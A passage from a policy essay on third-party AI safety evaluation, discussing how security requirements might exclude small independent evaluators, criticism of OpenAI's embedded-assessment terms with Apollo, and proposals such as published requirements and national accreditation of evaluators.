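Tiered access keeps costs down for most engagements, but a small firm could get stuck at the lowest tier, unable to win the work that would pay for better security. Tiers therefore work best when the developer also hosts a new firm's first sensitive project or funds its security upgrade.

### When security becomes a reason to refuse access

Critics fear that strict security rules will exclude independent testers. A university group or a five-person nonprofit may have good ideas about how to test a model but no money for an audit. Hurel and colleagues warn that security concerns already lead developers to restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. A developer free to set its own security requirements might make them so strict that no outside evaluator qualifies, and then claim the EU Code's exemption from using one.

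Strict rules could also increase the risk from developers sharing a contractor. If a new requirement cut the number of approved contractors from ten to three, more developers would use the same firm.

OpenAI's November agreements are a test of these fears. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security grounds, and that in many cases it approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but people in the field make similar criticisms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.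 She argues that talking to employees helps outsiders find what they have missed.

In response, OpenAI told the broadcaster that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Apollo says OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae. The terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

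Those terms are valuable because readers will at least know that something is missing, but they do not let anyone outside OpenAI check whether a security reason was genuine. It seems fair to say, as Thezvi does, that the arrangement is welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to accept it, but that it falls short of the "employee-like access" the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

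A developer can refuse access on vague security grounds whether or not security rules exist, but clear rules make such a refusal harder to defend. If the developer publishes its requirements in advance, a contractor that meets them can ask which one it supposedly failed. The developer should also have to offer a safer way to do the same test, such as having the contractor work on the developer's premises.

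Someone other than the developer should also decide whether a contractor qualifies. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit outside evaluators. An accredited contractor could show the same approval to every developer, which would save money and limit arbitrary refusals. Accreditation would need a cheap entry level and help with the costs, or it would shut out the small groups it is meant to protect.
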